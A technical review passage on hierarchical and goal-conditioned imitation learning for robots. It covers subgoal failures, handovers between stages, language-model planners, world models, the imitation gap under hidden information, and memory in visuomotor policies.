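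Exploration cannot explain gains from a fixed set of demonstrations, because an agent that only learns from recordings does not explore. Zhou and Kao make this point about HIQL, which far outperforms flat methods without collecting new experience. Nachum and colleagues did not test whether hierarchy helps an agent transfer what it has learned to new tasks.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, attribute the difficulty to long horizons, which cause two separate problems. The first is the build-up of errors in TD learning described earlier. In a task that takes 4,096 steps, value has to pass through 4,096 updates if each spans one step, but only 64 if each spans 64 steps. The second problem affects the policy. The correct action for a distant goal may depend on the layout of the whole maze, while for a nearby subgoal it depends only on the surroundings.

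Park and colleagues tested both explanations with up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The four simulated tasks were rearranging eight cubes, solving two button puzzles and guiding a humanoid through a giant maze. Flat cloning and three flat reinforcement learning methods all failed completely with the cubes, and none solved all four tasks. Enlarging one method's networks to 591 million parameters wasn't enough either. Two-level cloning made progress with the cubes even though it estimates no values, which is good evidence that a shorter horizon helps the policy itself. Shortening only the horizon of the value updates helped with other tasks. However, the researchers removed test goals that might require generalisation beyond the data, so their results show how hierarchy helps an agent learn long tasks, but not whether it helps with new ones.

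Subgoals do not consistently help cloning from smaller datasets. In the HIQL experiments, two-level cloning scored 64% in a large maze with the four-legged robot, compared with 20% for flat cloning. But in a version with camera images, two-level cloning scored 35% and flat cloning 71%. On CALVIN, a set of manipulation tasks, they scored 3 and 17 out of 100. HIQL scored 88%, 80% and 44 on the same three tests. One likely reason HIQL did better than two-level cloning is that its value estimates favour intermediate states that bring the goal closer, while the high level in plain cloning copies whatever states the demonstrators passed through.

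A flat policy can also gain much of the benefit of subgoals during training. Zhou and Kao's method, SAW, first trains a low-level policy on nearby goals. It then trains a flat policy to act towards a distant goal as the low-level policy would act towards a useful waypoint from the recordings. This encourages planning invariance without generating subgoals.

In a giant maze, SAW reached 73% with the four-legged robot and 35% with the humanoid, while HIQL reached 65% and 12%. Flat cloning scored zero with both robots. On manipulation tasks with camera images, SAW and HIQL were about equal. In these tests, subgoals were useful for training, but the finished policy did not need two levels. SAW needs recorded actions to train its flat policy, whereas a separate high level can learn from recordings without actions, as GHOST's did from videos of people.

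## Where subgoal hierarchies fail

Suppose a task has eight subgoals, and a robot reaches each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It completes the whole task with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. If the robot notices every failure and gets one independent retry at each subgoal, its probability of reaching each subgoal rises to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and its probability of completing the task rises to 0.99⁸, or 92%.

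The second figure is usually too optimistic, because a retry starts from whatever state the failed attempt left behind. If retries work only half the time, for example because the first attempt knocked the mug over, the robot completes 66% of tasks (0.95⁸). If every failure has a lasting cause, such as a handle that the arm can't reach, retries don't help and the completion rate stays at 43%.

Whether a subgoal succeeds also depends on the state in which the previous one hands over to it. Ten demonstrated tasks of four subgoals each cover at most 30 of the 64 possible handovers between eight types of subgoal. If those 30 involve all the types equally, only about 10% of the 4,096 possible four-subgoal tasks use only demonstrated handovers. This limits the saving from reusable skills described earlier. If a subgoal succeeds 90% of the time after a familiar handover and 50% after an unfamiliar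 one, an eight-subgoal task with three unfamiliar handovers succeeds 7% of the time.

Low success on long tasks is not enough to show that handovers between stages cause the failures. Xu, Shang and Ferrara (2026) note in *Don't Drop the BATON* that π₀.₅ completed 38.7% of the stages but only 21.5% of the tasks on RoboMemArena, a set of 26 simulated household tasks with three to nine stages each. They attribute the difference to the handovers. But if a failed stage ends the attempt, six independent stages that each succeed 77% of the time would give similar figures, with about 21.5% of tasks and 45% of stages completed. The benchmark also tests memory, which is another source of failure.

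### A subgoal the low level cannot reach

A high-level policy trained by behaviour cloning may propose states that the low-level policy cannot reach. A language model may do the same, because it draws subgoals from general knowledge and has little information about what the arm can do. The robot then stops short of the target or repeats the same attempt until time runs out.

In *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*, Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (2026) tested a vision-language model, Qwen 3.6 27B, that commanded a robot directly. The model received camera images and object positions and replied with target poses for the gripper, each in effect a nearby subgoal for a conventional motion controller. On the simulated benchmark RoboLab-120, the model's plan had the right objects, destination and order in 95% of scenes, but the robot completed only 8.3% of the tasks.

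Only 36% of the motion commands were correct. The controller rejected 32% as physically impossible. Another 15% had the right purpose but the wrong pose, such as closing the gripper above the object, and 16% were pointless, such as moving an empty gripper around.

One remedy is to let the high-level planner choose only subgoals that the low-level policy can reach within a set number of steps. However, *A tale of two goals* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) notes that this limits the planner to what the low-level policy can already do, and may exclude good routes.

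### An unfamiliar handover state

A demonstration of one task might end with the gripper above the object it has just released, while a demonstration of the next begins with the arm in its usual starting pose. If nobody recorded the two tasks in a row, no demonstration shows how to get from one state to the other.

In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) trained policies only on short LIBERO tasks, then tested them on five tasks that each combine two of the short ones. The VLA models often completed the first half and then almost stopped moving. π₀.₅ succeeded on the combined tasks 9.6% of the time.

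World Action Planner, their alternative, searches for the missing movement:

1. A vision-language model proposes an action, such as moving the gripper to a point above the next object.
2. A *world model*, which predicts the outcome of actions, generates a video of what would happen.
3. The vision-language model looks for problems in the video, such as a collision with the rim of a basket, and corrects the action.
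4. The system tries several nearby positions in the world model, predicts what the learned grasping policy would do from each, and picks the one with the best predicted result.
5. The robot moves there, and the grasping policy takes over.

The table gives success rates on the combined tasks, with 250 attempts per method.

| Method | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 9.6 |
| Three methods that improve on actions sampled from a VLA, using predicted outcomes | 12.0–20.0 |
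| The same planner without predicted outcomes | 42.0 |
| World Action Planner without the search in step 4 | 58.0 |
| World Action Planner | 72.0 |

About half of the gain over π₀.₅ came from adding a planner that could move the arm to the next object, and the other half from searching over predicted outcomes. Starting from the VLA's own actions helped much less, probably because a stalled policy generates few useful movements. The main drawback is delay, since the system has to generate video before it acts.

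Xu and colleagues' system, BATON, checks the handover state instead. A language-model agent lists the conditions that must hold before each subtask can begin, and a second agent compares these conditions with the camera images. For example, if opening a drawer has left the wrist rotated, ordinary motion commands turn it back before the VLA takes over.

BATON also practises subtasks separately. If each subtask takes an average of three attempts to succeed for the first time, a task of six subtasks would take about 3⁶ = 729 attempts when practised whole, but about 18 when the subtasks are practised separately. With 20 practice episodes per task, BATON completed 63.5% of RoboMemArena tasks, compared with 23.1% for a similar system that used the same VLA but practised whole tasks.

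To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues kept the separate practice and removed one kind of transition check at a time. Success fell to about 38% on average, and checks between subtasks mattered more than the check just before the VLA takes over. This result is better evidence that handovers matter than the gap between stages and tasks is. On a real arm, BATON completed 19 of 40 two-object tasks, while π₀.₅ completed 3.

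More demonstrations may not help if they leave out the transitions between subtasks. Xu and colleagues cite tests on a benchmark called BOSS, where changes in what the robot observes at these transitions cut the success of four policies by 34% to 67%. Using thirty times as many demonstrations did not remove the drop. Held-out subgoal sequences in the household benchmark ALFRED, discussed later, pose a similar problem.

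### A subgoal reached in a way that spoils the next

A robot can reach the subgoal "the gripper holds the mug" by gripping the handle or the rim, but perhaps the mug fits on a low shelf only when held by the handle. A *myopic* policy, which receives only the current subgoal, gets no information that favours the handle.

Suppose gripping the rim takes 20 steps and gripping the handle takes 25. Shelving the mug takes another 30 steps and works only with the handle grip. Each completed subgoal is worth 1, multiplied by 0.99 for every step from the start. If only the first subgoal counts, the rim is worth 0.99²⁰ = 0.82 and the handle 0.99²⁵ = 0.78, so the policy grips the rim. If shelving counts too, the handle is worth 0.78 + 0.99⁵⁵ = 1.35, more than the rim's 0.82.

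Serris and colleagues turned this idea into a method called GCP-N. The low-level policy receives its current subgoal and the N-th subgoal in the plan, and learns to value reaching every subgoal up to the N-th. They trained this policy by reinforcement learning with hindsight relabelling on four simulated tasks. An expert planner supplied the subgoals, so a poor plan could not have caused the failures. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over 50 training runs.

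| Task | Final goal only | Current subgoal only (myopic) | Next two (GCP-2) | Next three (GCP-3) | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car through a hallway | 86 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moving a ball through a maze | 2 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Moving a cart while balancing a pole | 93 | 99 | 99 | 90 | 78 |
| Walking with a humanoid | 0 | 0 | 46 | 18 | 0 |

The car moves at a constant speed and gets stuck if it touches a wall. Its subgoals specify a position but no direction, so the myopic agent could reach a subgoal while facing the wrong way for the next turn. The agent's 20% success rate is what it would get if it always reached one of the five test destinations and never the other four. The myopic humanoid sometimes reached its first subgoal with a stride so wide that it could not continue.

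Success rates don't capture all the drawbacks of myopia. In the maze, the myopic agent reached subgoals too fast to turn and bounced off walls, taking 510 steps on average compared with 335 for GCP-2. In the cart task, it braked before every subgoal, but it learned the task in less than half as many steps as GCP-2. Preparing for the next subgoal therefore slows learning when the task hardly requires it.

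On three of the four tasks, an agent that prepared for the whole plan did worse or learned more slowly than one that prepared for two subgoals, although in principle it should do at least as well. This happened because its value estimates did not reliably include rewards from distant subgoals. But two subgoals may not always be enough, since how a robot grips a mug could still matter five subgoals later.

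A low-level policy cloned from demonstrations may avoid some of these failures, because people usually choose a grip that suits the rest of the task. This would help only with the sequences they demonstrated. Xu and colleagues cite tests in which nine grasping policies completed the first subtask about 95% of the time, but their success rates on the next subtask ranged from 0% to 78%.

Using the complete state as the subgoal would solve the problem, because the robot would end in the same state however it got there. Planning invariance is therefore safe when the waypoint is a complete state, but can fail when the waypoint is only a position. But complete states are harder to reach, and Serris and colleagues note that agents given them may learn to match the position and ignore the joint angles.

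### Misjudging when a subgoal is complete

A system can move on from a subgoal too early, or stay on it too long and repeat finished work. When one instruction contains several tasks, a VLA model without a separate high-level component must itself detect when each task is finished.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *APT* with two tasks on a real arm: putting items in a storage box and closing it, and putting a vegetable on a plate. In *coaching*, a person did the high level's job by giving the second instruction after the robot had finished the first task. In *chaining*, one prompt described both tasks. All the objects had appeared in training.

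With coaching, π₀.₅ and APT, the paper's own model, performed similarly. With chaining, π₀.₅ completed both tasks in none of 20 attempts and APT in 13. When the tasks were tested separately, π₀.₅ succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts at the storage task and 27 of 30 at the plate task. If success on one task were independent of success on the other, the separate results would imply about 14 successes in 20 chained attempts for π₀.₅ and about 16 for APT.

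In 12 of its 20 failures, π₀.₅ did the wrong subtask or switched at the wrong time, and in the other 8 it chose the wrong object or destination within a task. It often put the objects for both tasks in the box and then stopped. In other tests, it kept pushing clutter aside after the target was free. It also often did not move if another object was already on the plate, perhaps because the task looked finished. APT made fewer of these mistakes, but sometimes left the box open. Even the newer π₀.₇ needs coaching on some tasks, as a later section describes.

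APT first trains its action network on images alone, then adds instructions. Xu and colleagues argue that an untrained action network tends to learn the vision shortcut and damages the language model's representations. In simulated pick-and-place tests with unfamiliar objects, this two-stage training raised success from 56% to 84%. The chaining results are less conclusive about the cause, because APT and π₀.₅ also use different vision-language models and action representations.

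### What a language-model planner can fix

A planner that observes the result of each step can decide when a subgoal is complete, correct a bad handover state and retry after a failure. *AgenticRoboRL* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) tests how much a better planner helps when the low-level VLA policy stays the same. The planner is a 9-billion-parameter language model that calls the VLA as a tool and receives new observations after each call. It learned first from successful runs by a larger planner, then through reinforcement learning that rewarded only task completion.

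The table gives success rates in percent on LIBERO-PRO, first with a changed task and then with objects swapped. All the planners used the same VLA, and some also had notes from earlier practice on the tasks.

| Planner | Object suite | Long tasks | All suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (VLA alone) | 71 / 78 | 49 / 14 | 50.0 |
| 9B, untrained | 19 / 15 | 9 / 4 | 18.1 |
| 9B, trained | 96 / 95 | 41 / 39 | 71.0 |
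| 27B, with notes | 93 / 85 | 66 / 52 | 74.0 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7), with notes | 88 / 90 | 71 / 62 | 82.4 |

An untrained planner made the robot perform much worse, so adding a hierarchy does not automatically help. After training, the planner removed nearly all failures in the object suite. The VLA could already grasp and place these objects, but it mainly struggled to choose which object to act on and where. But the planner had been trained on the same changed tasks from other starting positions, so these results don't show that it can handle new instructions.

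The long tasks remained difficult. When the task changed, the trained planner did worse than the VLA alone. But Claude Code succeeded in 71% and 62% of attempts with the same VLA, which suggests that many of the trained planner's failures came from poor planning. At most about 29% and 38% of attempts failed in ways that no planner could have avoided with this VLA.

The planner also helped with unfamiliar starting states. On LIBERO-Plus, it succeeded in 75.2% of tasks that changed the robot's starting pose, compared with 46.2% for the best VLA policy in Liu and colleagues' comparison. But X-VLA, a policy with no planner, scored 89.7% on these tasks in Xu, Zhu and colleagues' comparison, so a planner is not the only solution.

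Planning cannot replace a missing motor skill. In the RoboLab-120 experiments, the untrained Qwen model completed only 9% of tasks even when it had the right plan and located the right objects. Pikus and colleagues then trained the model's motion commands on 40 simple simulated tasks outside the benchmark. The same model both plans and chooses gripper poses, without a separate VLA policy.

After training, 85% of the model's motion commands were correct, and it completed 74.0% of the tasks. OpenAI's much larger GPT-6 Astra completed 72.2%. The trained model's choices of objects, destination and order matched those of the untrained model in more than 90% of scenes, so most of the improvement came from better movement.

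If any wrong command made the whole task fail, a model that chose each command with 85% accuracy would complete only 20% of ten-command tasks. The much higher success rate suggests that the model often recovers from mistakes, which it can do because the controller reports the outcome of each command. The reward also discouraged the model from stopping at subgoals, since approaching, grasping, lifting and carrying an object earned at most 0.9 in total, while completing the task earned about 5.

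### What predictive models learn from experts

Searching over predicted outcomes helps only if the predictions are accurate for actions that an expert would not take. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows why expert demonstrations may be poor training data for learning such predictions. If an expert always moves towards a block from far away, a world model can predict the next state while ignoring the action, just as a policy can ignore its goal when each scene has only one task.

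World models trained on four simulated tasks were tested on eight variants with new goals. In one variant, models trained on demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block had to predict and plan movements that avoided it. Each position and each action appeared in training, but many combinations of the two were rare or absent.

Nam and colleagues tested whether the models used the action by keeping the state fixed and substituting other actions. The predictions changed less in states where experts nearly always acted the same way. This fits the explanation, although a small change can also be correct.

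Some models received the true positions of the objects instead of images, which ruled out perception errors. Planning with these models worked as well as with images, or better, in tasks that required only free movement. It got worse in tasks that required contact with objects, where prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand. A world model may therefore be reliable for moving the arm between subtasks but much less reliable for choosing a grip that suits the next subtask.

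World Action Planner is trained on more than expert behaviour. In tests of the world model, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to demonstrated movements so that the model would learn about other actions. For a new task on a real robot, they trained the model further on ten failed attempts. The planner then succeeded in 65% of attempts at two such tasks when it used predicted outcomes, compared with 10% when it did not.

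They also proved that in small, finite problems a planner's worst-case shortfall need not grow with the number of tasks, because each observed transition helps the model predict outcomes for every task, while an expert's action is an example for only one. However, the planner in this theorem chooses its own exploration and can recognise success on a new task. The guarantee also favours planning only when there are very many tasks. With 100 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 10 steps and an allowed shortfall of 1, the threshold is about 4 million tasks, ignoring constant factors.

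## Hidden information, search and memory

Most of the tests so far put everything the robot needed in view of its cameras. In a real kitchen, the mug may be behind a cupboard door, and the robot has to find it. A *belief* is a probability distribution over whatever is hidden, given what the agent has observed. An agent can use a belief to search sensibly, but demonstrations often come from people or programs that didn't need to search.

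### A mug in one of four cupboards

Suppose a mug is equally likely to be in any of four closed cupboards. A searcher starts with the belief (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). If the first cupboard is empty, the belief becomes (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the searcher never reopens a cupboard, it always finds the mug, after an average of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 openings.

Suppose the demonstrator knows which of four closed cupboards holds the mug and goes straight to it. The imitator's camera shows the same four closed doors every time, and the mug is behind each door in a quarter of the demonstrations. The cloning loss is lowest when the policy gives each door a probability of 1/4, so the imitator opens one at random and finds the mug 25% of the time. No demonstration shows what to do after opening an empty cupboard. Even if the policy closed the door and picked again at random, it would need four openings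 on average, because it would sometimes reopen a cupboard it had already checked.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the two policies the *imitation gap*. Let f(s) be the part of the state s that the imitator observes. They proved that perfect training produces the policy

π_imitator(a | o) = E[ π_demonstrator(a | s) | f(s) = o ]

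which averages the demonstrator's choices over all the states that produce the same observation. More demonstrations make the estimate of this average more precise, but the average itself stays the same.

Sometimes the average is worse than doing something the demonstrator never does. In one of their examples, an agent faces four doors. One has a combination lock and a reward of 1 behind it. Of the three unlocked doors, one has a reward of 2 behind it and the other two each carry a penalty of 2. The demonstrator knows where the larger reward is and opens that door. The imitator picks one of the three unlocked doors at random, for an average of −2/3. Without the demonstrator's knowledge, the best plan is to work out the combination, but no demonstration shows this.

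The gap can also slow the imitator down. In another example, the goal is at one end of a corridor, and the imitator cannot tell which end until it gets close. The demonstrator walks left in half of the episodes and right in the other half, so the imitator moves left or right at random at each step until it sees an end. If each end is 10 cells away and the agent sees one cell ahead, it takes 81 steps on average to see an end and another 10 to reach the goal. An agent that picked a direction and kept to it would need 19 steps in total, on average.

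Two remedies need information that the demonstrations don't contain. Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, imitates the demonstrator only where the imitator's observations are enough to reproduce the demonstrator's choice, and learns from rewards elsewhere. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) adds prior assumptions about the penalty for exploring.

### When a policy treats its own actions as evidence

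Remembering past actions would help the imitator avoid reopening empty cupboards, but it can also cause a new error. In the demonstrations, the demonstrator always opened the cupboard that held the mug, so the choice of cupboard is strong evidence of the mug's location. A sequence model, which predicts each action from everything that came before, learns this connection. When the model itself picks cupboard 2 at random, that action enters its history just as a demonstrator's would, and the model then predicts with certainty that cupboard 2 holds the mug. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this *self-delusion* in *Shaking the foundations*.

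Let θ be the hidden fact, a an action and o its result. The correct belief depends on who chose the action:

- for a demonstrator's action, P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- for the model's own action, P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks an action chosen without knowledge of θ. The factor P(a | θ) is the probability of the action given each possible value of θ, and it provides information about θ only if whoever acted knew θ.

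One of Ortega and colleagues' examples has five levers. The best lever pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The demonstrator pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model starts by pulling lever 3 and gets nothing, its belief that lever 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If the model wrongly includes the factor P(a | θ), the belief rises to 33% instead. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, the model with this error settled on a wrong lever twice. With the correct formula, it ended up mostly pulling the best lever in all three runs.

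Goals can mislead a policy in the same way, because choosing a goal is also an action. Suppose demonstrators always took the mug out of a cupboard and put it down in front of that cupboard. After hindsight relabelling, every example whose goal image shows the mug in front of cupboard 2 comes from an episode in which the mug started inside cupboard 2. A user who supplies that image is only specifying where the mug should end up, but the policy will open cupboard 2.

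Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, worked out when a history of observations and actions solves the problem. They consider a hidden fact that stays fixed for the whole episode, and their result needs three conditions:

- The history must eventually reveal the hidden fact.
- The agent must be able to recover from its early mistakes.
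- Training must use the agent's own attempts, as DAgger does, and not only recordings of the demonstrator.

Under these conditions, the agent's average reward per step approaches the demonstrator's as episodes get longer. Behavioural cloning has no such guarantee, because mistakes before the agent has identified the hidden fact can affect the rest of the episode. In a version of the lever problem, small changes in noise determined whether a cloned policy worked. When it failed, it repeated its first choice for 2,000 steps and was right in a fifth of episodes. Swamy and colleagues also trained a simulated running robot whose target speed was hidden. Giving the policy a five-step history made it worse on average with behavioural cloning, but did not cause a similar decline with DAgger.

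DAgger would solve the cupboard problem for an imitator with memory. When the imitator opens an empty cupboard, the expert points to the right one, which is equally likely to be any of the other three, so the imitator learns to choose among the cupboards it hasn't tried. However, an expert who knows the answer never recommends an action whose only purpose is to gather information. The expert would never tell the imitator to read a note on the fridge giving the mug's location, or suggest the combination lock in the example with four doors.

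Recordings alone cannot supply these corrections. If the model opens cupboard 2 where the demonstrator opened cupboard 3, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with cupboard 2 doesn't show this either, because the mug was somewhere else in that episode. Ortega and colleagues note that this problem remains even if the data contain every possible sequence. The problem matters less when observations soon reveal the hidden fact, as they often do.

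### SPOC and searching without demonstrations of search

In *SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), an agent learned to search for objects by imitating a demonstrator that always took the shortest path. The demonstrator was a planning program that knew the layout of each simulated house and the position of every object. The agent received only an instruction and the images from two cameras, but it found the target in 57% of episodes in unseen houses. It looked into rooms and turned back when the target wasn't there, although no shortest path includes such detours. The imitation gap suggests that a robot cannot learn to search from such a demonstrator, and an earlier result seemed to confirm this. In that work, navigation agents that imitated shortest paths found the target in 4.4% of episodes, compared with about 35% for agents that imitated people.

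The table shows how changes to the system affected its success rate at finding objects. The baseline rate is 57% for a policy trained only on this task and 55% for one trained on four tasks.

| Change | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 recordings instead of 100,000 | 57.0 | 19.0 |
| 100 houses instead of 10,000, same number of recordings | 57.0 | 43.5 |
| Demonstrator explores until the target is in view | 57.0 | 46.5 |
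| Training on sequences of 10 images instead of 100 | 55.0 | 34.0 |
| Older image network | 55.0 | 19.6 |
| Simulator indicates the target whenever it is in view | 55.0 | 85.0 |

Using too few houses may partly explain why earlier attempts failed, as Ehsani and colleagues suggest, but it can't be the whole explanation, because their own policy reached 43.5% with only 100 houses. The image network made a larger difference, and the two sets of results also come from different test environments. Most of the remaining failures probably came from not recognising the target, since at most 15% of episodes failed when the simulator pointed it out (last row).

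This is consistent with the result about averaging. A shortest path to a mug in the bedroom may start in the kitchen and cross the hall, so the demonstrations often show the robot leaving rooms that don't contain the target. The average action in such a room is to head for a doorway that often leads to the target, which is a reasonable way to search. By contrast, a demonstrator who knows which closed cupboard holds the mug never opens the wrong one. Ehsani and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the gain from longer sequences, which help a policy avoid rooms it has already searched. The policy also samples its actions from its predicted probabilities, so it is less likely to make the same wrong choice every time.

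### Why a longer history can hurt

Giving a policy a memory of past observations often makes it worse, even though the policy could in principle ignore the memory. Demonstrators move smoothly, so each action usually resembles the last one. If a demonstrator continues the same movement on 95% of steps, a policy that repeats its previous action is right 95% of the time, but it never starts or stops anything. A policy can learn to do this even if the previous action isn't an input, because it can infer that action from two successive images. Researchers call this the *copycat problem*, a case of *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's decision but does not cause it. Swamy and colleagues cite driving systems that kept repeating their own steering, braking or acceleration.

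*BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the main problem as demonstrations that cover too few histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, but skilled demonstrators produce only a narrow selection, so a single missed grasp can give the robot a history unlike any in the demonstrations.

Mark and colleagues trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit password on buttons that changed places between episodes. They also trained the policy to predict how many buttons it had already pressed, which is the information it needs. Accuracy improved on unseen demonstrations, but on the policy's own attempts it fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had learned to count presses in a way that worked only for demonstrators' histories.

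Predicting longer action chunks helped. With chunks of 10 actions, errors in the press count grew by a factor of 7.2 between demonstrations and the policy's own attempts, compared with 2.9 for chunks of 50. Longer chunks helped even when the robot carried out only the first 10 actions of each, so the benefit came partly from what the network learned and not just from making fewer decisions.

### Remembering less, or retrieving only what matters

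Big Picture Policies (BPP) replaces the full history with a few *key frames*. For each task, a person describes the events that matter, such as a drawer opening. A vision-language model checks the camera images for these events once a second, and the policy receives the current image and the first image of each event. A missed grasp adds no key frame, so the policy's input still looks like one from a clean demonstration.

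The table gives success rates in percent on a real two-armed robot. Past-action prediction is an earlier method that gives the policy the full history and also trains it to predict its past actions.

| Task | Current image only | Full history | Past-action prediction | BPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key in one of six drawers | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| Put in two handfuls of marshmallows, then press a button | 40.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 65.0 |
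| Swap a mug in a coffee machine | 0.0 | 5.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Sort stacked pieces, then restack them in order | 6.5 | 21.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Mean of the four tasks | 14.4 | 12.8 | 31.8 | 53.6 |

Giving the policy its full history lowered success on two of the four tasks. With marshmallows, the policy sometimes made the dropping movement with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration. Without any history, the robot repeatedly opened and closed the same drawer. Past-action prediction helped when earlier movements showed how far the task had progressed. But the robot pulls away from a drawer in the same way whether the drawer was empty or it failed to grasp the key, so its past movements don't distinguish the two cases.

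The drawer task is the closest of these to the four cupboards, and BPP searched the drawers systematically without going back to any. Its 33.3% success rate is consistent with as few as three successes in nine attempts, so the exact figure means little. Many of the failures happened in situations missing from the demonstrations, such as dropping the key inside a drawer. BPP is also limited by its vision-language model, which takes three to five seconds to respond and occasionally makes false detections. In the mug task, a policy with full history caught up with BPP after enough additional demonstrations, which supports the coverage explanation.

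HALO, from *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (Shah, Li and colleagues, 2026), stores the whole history of observations and actions. At each step, the network scores every stored entry for relevance to the current situation, and the policy receives only the highest-scoring ones. To teach the network what is relevant, language models write questions about each recording, such as where an object was earlier, and the policy learns to answer them while it learns to act.

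The tasks last up to eight minutes and require the robot to remember a location, a count, the container an object came from, or how long a stove has been on. HALO succeeded in 41% of simulated attempts and 55% of real ones, compared with 22% and 36% for a standard transformer with access to the full history. Without the questions, simulated success fell to 31%. Limiting retrieval added about nine points. The best number of entries is uncertain, because success was 40% with four entries, 52% with eight, 33% with 16 and 44% with 24, an irregular pattern that suggests a lot of noise.

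What a memory should contain depends on the task. Hand-written rules for what to store did slightly better than HALO at finding an object seen earlier (68% against 64%), but averaged only 29% across the four simulated tasks. Counting was hard for every method, and HALO stored the right number of objects in 26% of simulated attempts.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, ask how little a policy can remember and still reproduce a given expert. In their main example, a robot briefly receives two binary signals, one for which side to grasp and one for where to place the object, and then has to wait. It needs 2 bits of memory while it waits, 1 bit after the grasp and none after the placement. If the second signal will appear again before the placement, the robot doesn't need to remember it.

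By this reasoning, if the demonstrator always searches the four cupboards from left to right, the imitator has to remember only how many it has opened, which takes at most 2 bits. If the order varies, it has to remember which ones it has opened, which takes up to about 4 bits. If the demonstrator leaves the doors open, the camera shows which cupboards have been opened, so the imitator needs no memory.

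Small memories were possible but hard to learn. In one task, the robot handled an object with one of up to 512 hidden masses, which never affected the expert's choice of action. The learned memory held at most 0.1 bits during the grasp, so the policy had discarded information about the mass. Learning what to keep is harder, because all demonstrators act the same way while waiting, so the cloning loss during the wait does not reward storing the signals. Li and colleagues therefore also trained the memory to predict the expert's later actions, which raised success from 8% to 57% with camera images and the longest delay. On a standard memory test with a delay of 100 steps, none of 32 training runs learned to keep 2 or 3 bits reliably.

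These methods help with information the robot has already observed, but better memory alone doesn't close the imitation gap. Li and colleagues explicitly assume that the history determines what the expert does, which rules out a demonstrator with private knowledge of where the mug is.

### Causal imitation and what it assumes

Another approach is to work out which observations the imitator can safely use. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026), a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing. The imitator has only a compass, whose reading depends on both the robot's direction and a hidden wind that also pushes the robot. In the demonstrations, an eastward gust might make the compass read east and also make the expert turn right. An imitator that learns to turn right whenever the compass reads east will walk into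 walls when the wind changes.

The remedy starts from a *causal diagram*, which shows which variables influence which others. For each action, a rule called the sequential π-backdoor criterion selects a set of observations that blocks every connection between the action and the final outcome except the action's own effects. Here it keeps the robot's position, joint angles and speeds and leaves out the compass. The policy learns only from the observations kept.

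Errors can still compound when an agent uses the right observations. Cloning with only these observations reached 89% of the expert's success in a medium maze, 71% in a large one and 31% with a humanoid. Two new methods that also learn from the robot's own attempts averaged about 90% of the expert's success, while methods that used every observation almost always failed.

Tagor and colleagues built the mazes themselves, so they had a correct causal diagram. Their method also assumes that influences fade within a limited time and that the diagram stays the same at every step. Those assumptions are plausible for a list of joint angles and sensor readings, but nobody has such a diagram for the pixels of a kitchen camera. The method can't supply missing information either. With four closed cupboards, there is no misleading observation to remove, and the imitator still has to guess.

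An alternative is to assume that the data contain an *instrument*, something that changes the recorded action but affects the outcome only through that action. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during holidays, so higher prices may appear to increase sales. Fuel costs change prices without changing demand, so researchers can use them to estimate the true effect of price on sales. Shao treats imitation with hidden influences as a related mathematical problem. Like the alternatives, this assumption comes from outside the demonstrations.

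### An unfamiliar environment hides something too

A robot in a new kitchen may not recognise the right object even if every relevant object is in view. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this should count as partial observability. In their example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map, or it can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. After enough training on a fixed set of zoos, the robot reads all of their maps perfectly, so reinforcement learning trains it to use the map. A new zoo's map also shows where the otters are, but the robot's training doesn't determine how to read it. The robot might read it correctly only 80% of the time, and looking through the windows would then be better.

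Let D be the training experience and M a possible environment. Many environments are consistent with D, and the belief P(M | D) gives the probability of each. Ghosh and colleagues define an *epistemic POMDP*, a decision problem in which each episode takes place in an environment drawn from this belief, and the agent is not told which one. A policy's performance in this problem equals its expected performance at test time if the prior behind the belief is correct. The best policy for new environments may therefore need to gather information and remember it, even if the best policy in each training environment does not.

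In one experiment, an agent had to label pictures of clothing. It lost a point for each wrong guess and could keep guessing until it was right. A standard reinforcement learning agent learned to give the same answer every time it saw the same picture, which is ideal for training pictures. When its first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess indefinitely. An agent that worked down its list of likely labels scored the same in training but did much better on new pictures.

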